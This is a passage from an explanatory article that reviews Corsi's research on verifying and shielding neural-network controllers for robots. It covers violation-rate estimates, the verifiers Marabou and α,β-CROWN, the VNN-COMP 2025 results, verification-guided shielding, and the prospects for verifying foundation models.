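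All six collision rates are below the violation rates, but a violation rate isn't an upper bound on the collision rate, because it can't limit the probability of failures that its rules don't describe. Corsi and colleagues also report a network that obeyed all 15 standard rules of the benchmark, giving it a violation rate of zero, yet had an estimated collision rate of 0.56 per cent. They reasonably take this as evidence that the standard rules miss some dangers.

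Sampling only situations that the agent can actually get into can bring the measure closer to real failures. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026), which Corsi did not co-write, does this for recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier inputs from step to step. Most combinations of numbers in that memory could never result from a real sequence of events, so sampling them evenly would give a misleading violation rate. The paper's method, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier to recognise the memories that the policy can produce, then estimates how many of those lead to a bad action. Because the exact problem is again #P-hard, the method gives an estimate with a stated margin of error and confidence.

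This makes the figure more realistic, but it loses some of the independence from test conditions that made formal verification attractive. The classifier learns from situations the policy produced during training. If the agent later works in a different environment, memories that the classifier rejected as impossible may occur.

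## How far do the guarantees reach, on large networks and on real robots?

Random sampling works on a network of any size, but guaranteeing a hard rule requires a proof, which the verifier can only provide if it finishes running. In his thesis, Corsi sorts verifiers into two families. Optimisation methods search for an input that breaks the rule. Reachability methods work out which outputs the network can produce and check whether any of them is forbidden.

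### Splitting cases

The search would be easy for any one fixed combination of ReLU units that return zero and units that pass their input on, because the network would then reduce to linear formulas. But the Turtlebot's 32 units have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such combinations.

Reluplex, the method from Katz's 2017 paper, avoids listing every combination of ReLU cases. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and at first allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then fixes the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the fixes keep undoing each other. Corsi used its successor, Marabou, for the Turtlebot.

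A verifier can return SAT as soon as it finds one violating input, but to return UNSAT it has to rule out every possible violation. Safe networks can therefore take the longest to verify. For example, in the thesis Corsi checked 60 ordinary Turtlebot networks and 60 that he had trained to respect three soft rules. He ran three queries on each network, or 180 per group, with a limit of 36 hours per query.

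| Training | Violation found | Rule proved | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 171 | 0 | 9 |
| With soft rules | 31 | 113 | 36 |

Training with the rules made proofs possible, which is encouraging for his programme. It also left four times as many queries unanswered.

Sequences of decisions are even harder to verify, because each step needs its own copy of the network. Twelve copies of the Turtlebot's network have 384 ReLU units, which helps explain why so many of the 12-step queries timed out.

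### Propagating bounds

Reachability methods pass ranges through the network, as ProVe does, and the ranges tend to come out too wide. Take a network that computes

ReLU(x) − x

for x between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such an x unchanged, so the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they were unrelated. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0], so the calculated output range is [−1, 1]. Cutting the input range in half gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each half. Proving that the output stays below 0.01 takes seven rounds of halving, or 128 pieces, and no number of cuts proves that it never rises above 0. With several inputs, the verifier may have to cut along each one, and the number of pieces multiplies.

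Newer methods carry formulas through the network for as long as they can. In this example, x is never negative, so the verifier can replace ReLU(x) with x and get exactly 0. If x runs from −1 to 1, it can't make that replacement, because ReLU changes its behaviour at zero. It can still bound ReLU(x) between two straight lines, x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above, which puts the output between −0.5 and 1. That is wider than the true range of 0 to 1, but narrower than the −1 to 2 that plain intervals would give.

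α,β-CROWN, which Corsi calls the state of the art among reachability methods, goes further by adjusting the lines to tighten the bounds. Using x itself as the lower line in this example raises the lower bound to 0, which is exact. If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases, so in practice the two families overlap. It also runs on graphics cards, which makes it fast. But both approaches struggle when a rule covers so many inputs that a large number of ReLU units could go either way.

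### The limits Corsi names

Corsi's own rules are difficult in this way. For example, the rule "If an obstacle is close on the right, never turn right" lets most of the other sensor readings take almost any value. Corsi notes that existing verifiers are fast only when the input set is narrow and the desired behaviour is well known.

Sequences of moves are also hard to verify. Doing so requires knowing how one set of sensor readings leads to the next, but a robot without a map cannot predict what its lidar will show after it moves. For the Turtlebot, Corsi and his co-authors made each turn 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighbouring lidar beams, so that after a right turn six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new. This method does not work for driving forward. That limitation matters little for a Turtlebot, which can only crash on a forward step. It matters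 more for a car or drone, whose momentum can make a crash unavoidable several steps before it happens.

Corsi and colleagues write that Marabou has only limited support for some activation functions used in place of ReLU, so it can't handle some advanced network designs. Their method also needs someone who knows how the robot and its surroundings behave and can express the requirements in logic. They also write that "it is not clear how to verify large language models".

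The thesis is less consistent about network size. In its conclusion, Corsi mentions verification tools that "scale well on state-of-the-art neural networks", but a few pages later he calls scalability "a crucial challenge" even for the best methods. The second remark is about verifiers that run repeatedly during training, which explains part of the difference. The claim that the tools scale well is still too strong, as results from the field's yearly competition show.

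### What verifiers attempt today

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 25 sets of tasks and rank seven tools. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Marabou is not among the seven. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. The next round was scheduled for July 2026.

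The networks in the tasks varied enormously in size:

| Task | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | controls a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | avoids aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | recognises images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | recognises images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
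| VGGNet16 | recognises images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

By comparison, the Turtlebot's network has 483 parameters. Researchers in the competition now try to verify networks far larger than Corsi's, but a network can be on the list even if no tool proved a rule for it.

The tasks are also less ambitious than their parameter counts suggest. The ViT task is to check whether an image keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, and some VGGNet16 tasks change only a single pixel. Such small changes leave most ReLU units firmly on or off, so these tasks may be easier to verify than a rule that covers a wide range of inputs to a much smaller robot controller. Even so, verifying a single instance of one benchmark in the competition can take several days, according to its creators.

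None of these results comes close to covering a large language model. The ViT networks have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, would be about 13,000 times as large as the larger ViT. The safeNLP task does deal with language, including harmful medical advice, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

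A proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. The competition therefore includes networks with planted violations that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. If a tool returns UNSAT on one of these networks, it probably has a bug.

Testing a network on its own leaves a further gap for robots, because a robot's actions change what it senses next. VNN-COMP tests a network's response to given inputs, while a complementary competition tests how a whole system behaves when a network controls it (Sasaki, 2026). The whole-system tests are therefore closer to Corsi's problem.

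### Running a shield only where it is needed

If no network passes the proof, a developer can add a shield that overrides unsafe actions. Software builds the shield by treating the rule as a game in which the environment sets the sensor readings and the shield selects the action. For every possible reading, the shield must have an action that keeps the rule satisfied.

When Corsi and colleagues ran a shield at every step on the five best Particle World agents, none of them collided, but the agents took 31 to 40 times as long to run. Most of the extra computation made no difference, because the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

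Corsi had met a similar problem in his thesis, where he proposed a simple controller that would look up each input in a list of known violating regions. A robot arm takes about 0.01 seconds to make a small movement, and a short list could be searched quickly enough to keep up. But with a violation rate of about 12 per cent, the lookup took 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as the movement.

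The 2024 method, verification-guided shielding, uses proofs to decide where the shield can stay off. It has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe splits the input set into regions that are probably safe and regions that may not be. This took four to eight minutes per agent in Particle World.
2. Marabou checks every region that ε-ProVe labelled safe. If it finds a violation, the region moves to the unsafe list. This took about two hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors.
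3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.
4. A solver can compress the list into a shorter logical formula. The researchers left this step out of their speed tests because it made the lookup slightly slower.
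5. When the robot runs, it checks whether its current input is in an unsafe region and turns on the shield only if it is.

A mistake by ε-ProVe in step 1 doesn't affect the final guarantee as long as Marabou checks the region in step 2. This is a good use of an approximate method, because the sampling still does most of the sorting.

| Task | Slowdown with the shield always on | Slowdown with the guided shield | Share of steps with the guided shield on |
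|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 29–45% |
| Robot navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 1–62% |

The saving is real, but for navigation Corsi and colleagues skipped the proof in step 2 to save time and relied on ε-ProVe alone. The robot therefore had only a probabilistic guarantee wherever the shield was off. This affects the most impressive results, because all the agents that needed the shield for less than 5 per cent of steps were navigation agents. The navigation network was still tiny, with two layers of 32 units. Corsi and colleagues demonstrated a fully proved version of the method only in Particle World, the simpler of the two tasks.

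The lookup also takes time. One navigation agent used the shield on 1.3 per cent of its steps, which should have added about 5 per cent to its running time, but it took 1.6 times as long as it did without a shield. Checking whether the shield was needed probably took up most of the extra time.

It is also unclear how well the shielded agents did their job. Without a shield, the Particle World agents had collision rates of at most 0.62 per cent, yet the shield changed 5 to 11 per cent of their actions. This may be because a collision ends the episode, whereas a shielded agent carries on and may try the same bad move repeatedly. The main results don't include how often the shielded agents reached the target, so we can't tell from them whether some agents got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that a shield's replacement action is safe but not necessarily the best one.

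### From tolerance to "absolute compliance"

In his thesis, Corsi accepted a tolerance and criticised hard-coded shields for going against the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents find original strategies. The 2024 paper instead stresses "the absolute compliance of DRL policies with user-specified safety and behavioral requirements".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. He objected to shields mainly because they limit what an agent can try while it is learning, and verification-guided shielding starts only after training. In the thesis he also insisted on proof for hard constraints, and its lookup controller was already a simple shield. But the thesis required the network itself to pass, whereas he now accepts a network with faults as long as the network and shield together obey the rules.

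Corsi's thesis and the 2024 wording still differ on behavioural rules. In the thesis, Corsi treats these rules as soft constraints and even suggests that dangerous decisions could sometimes bring long-term benefits. The 2024 wording does not allow for that, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every preference a designer has, such as the racing driver's ideal line.

A strict rule is also easier for a shield to enforce than a tolerance. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the risk within a chosen limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. In a rough version of the argument, a robot has an equal chance of entering either of two corridors, each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the permitted risk is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor, whether left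 or right, is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow one that always crashes.

Absolute safety avoids this problem because the shield can block every action that might lead to a crash. But when outcomes are uncertain, the shield may block nearly every action. Heck and colleagues point out that absolute safety is often unattainable, so Corsi's stricter standard is better suited to robots that move predictably than to robots in a crowd.

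Corsi has continued to work on shields, and his home page lists three co-written papers on them from 2025. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with inputs and actions that vary continuously, as a robot's speed does. A shield is realisable if it always has a permitted action available. For example, a robot that is forbidden both to stop and to come within 10 centimetres of a wall may have no permitted action in a dead end. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* is about explaining why a set of rules cannot be enforced. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* concerns rules with values that can change, such as a minimum distance. These are practical problems in putting a shield on a real robot, but none of the papers is about proving properties of larger networks.

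### Foundation models and world models

Corsi is nevertheless moving toward larger networks. In his May 2025 talk, he said that new safety challenges come from the growing use of world models, which predict what will happen next, and from the rise of foundation models, large networks trained on broad data that people adapt to many tasks. The following month, he joined SAFRON, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, to study controlling robots with language models and with models that combine vision, language and action. He writes that these models "cannot simply be treated as black boxes".

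That is a goal, and his earlier methods don't yet show how to achieve it. Marabou cannot prove a rule about a network of this size, and verification-guided shielding depends on such proofs. ε-ProVe could in principle sample any network, but its regions would be hard to define when the input is a camera image or a sentence. For example, no simple range of pixel values means "an obstacle within 7 centimetres", as a range of lidar readings does.

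A shield that is always on looks more promising, because it checks the action however the network produced it. Its running time also matters less for a large model. If a shield takes 34 times as long as a tiny network's decision, it adds only 3.4 per cent to the running time of a model a thousand times slower than that network. The shield still needs reliable sensors, a written rule and an accurate description of how the robot moves. A learned world model might provide that description, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the model's predictions are.
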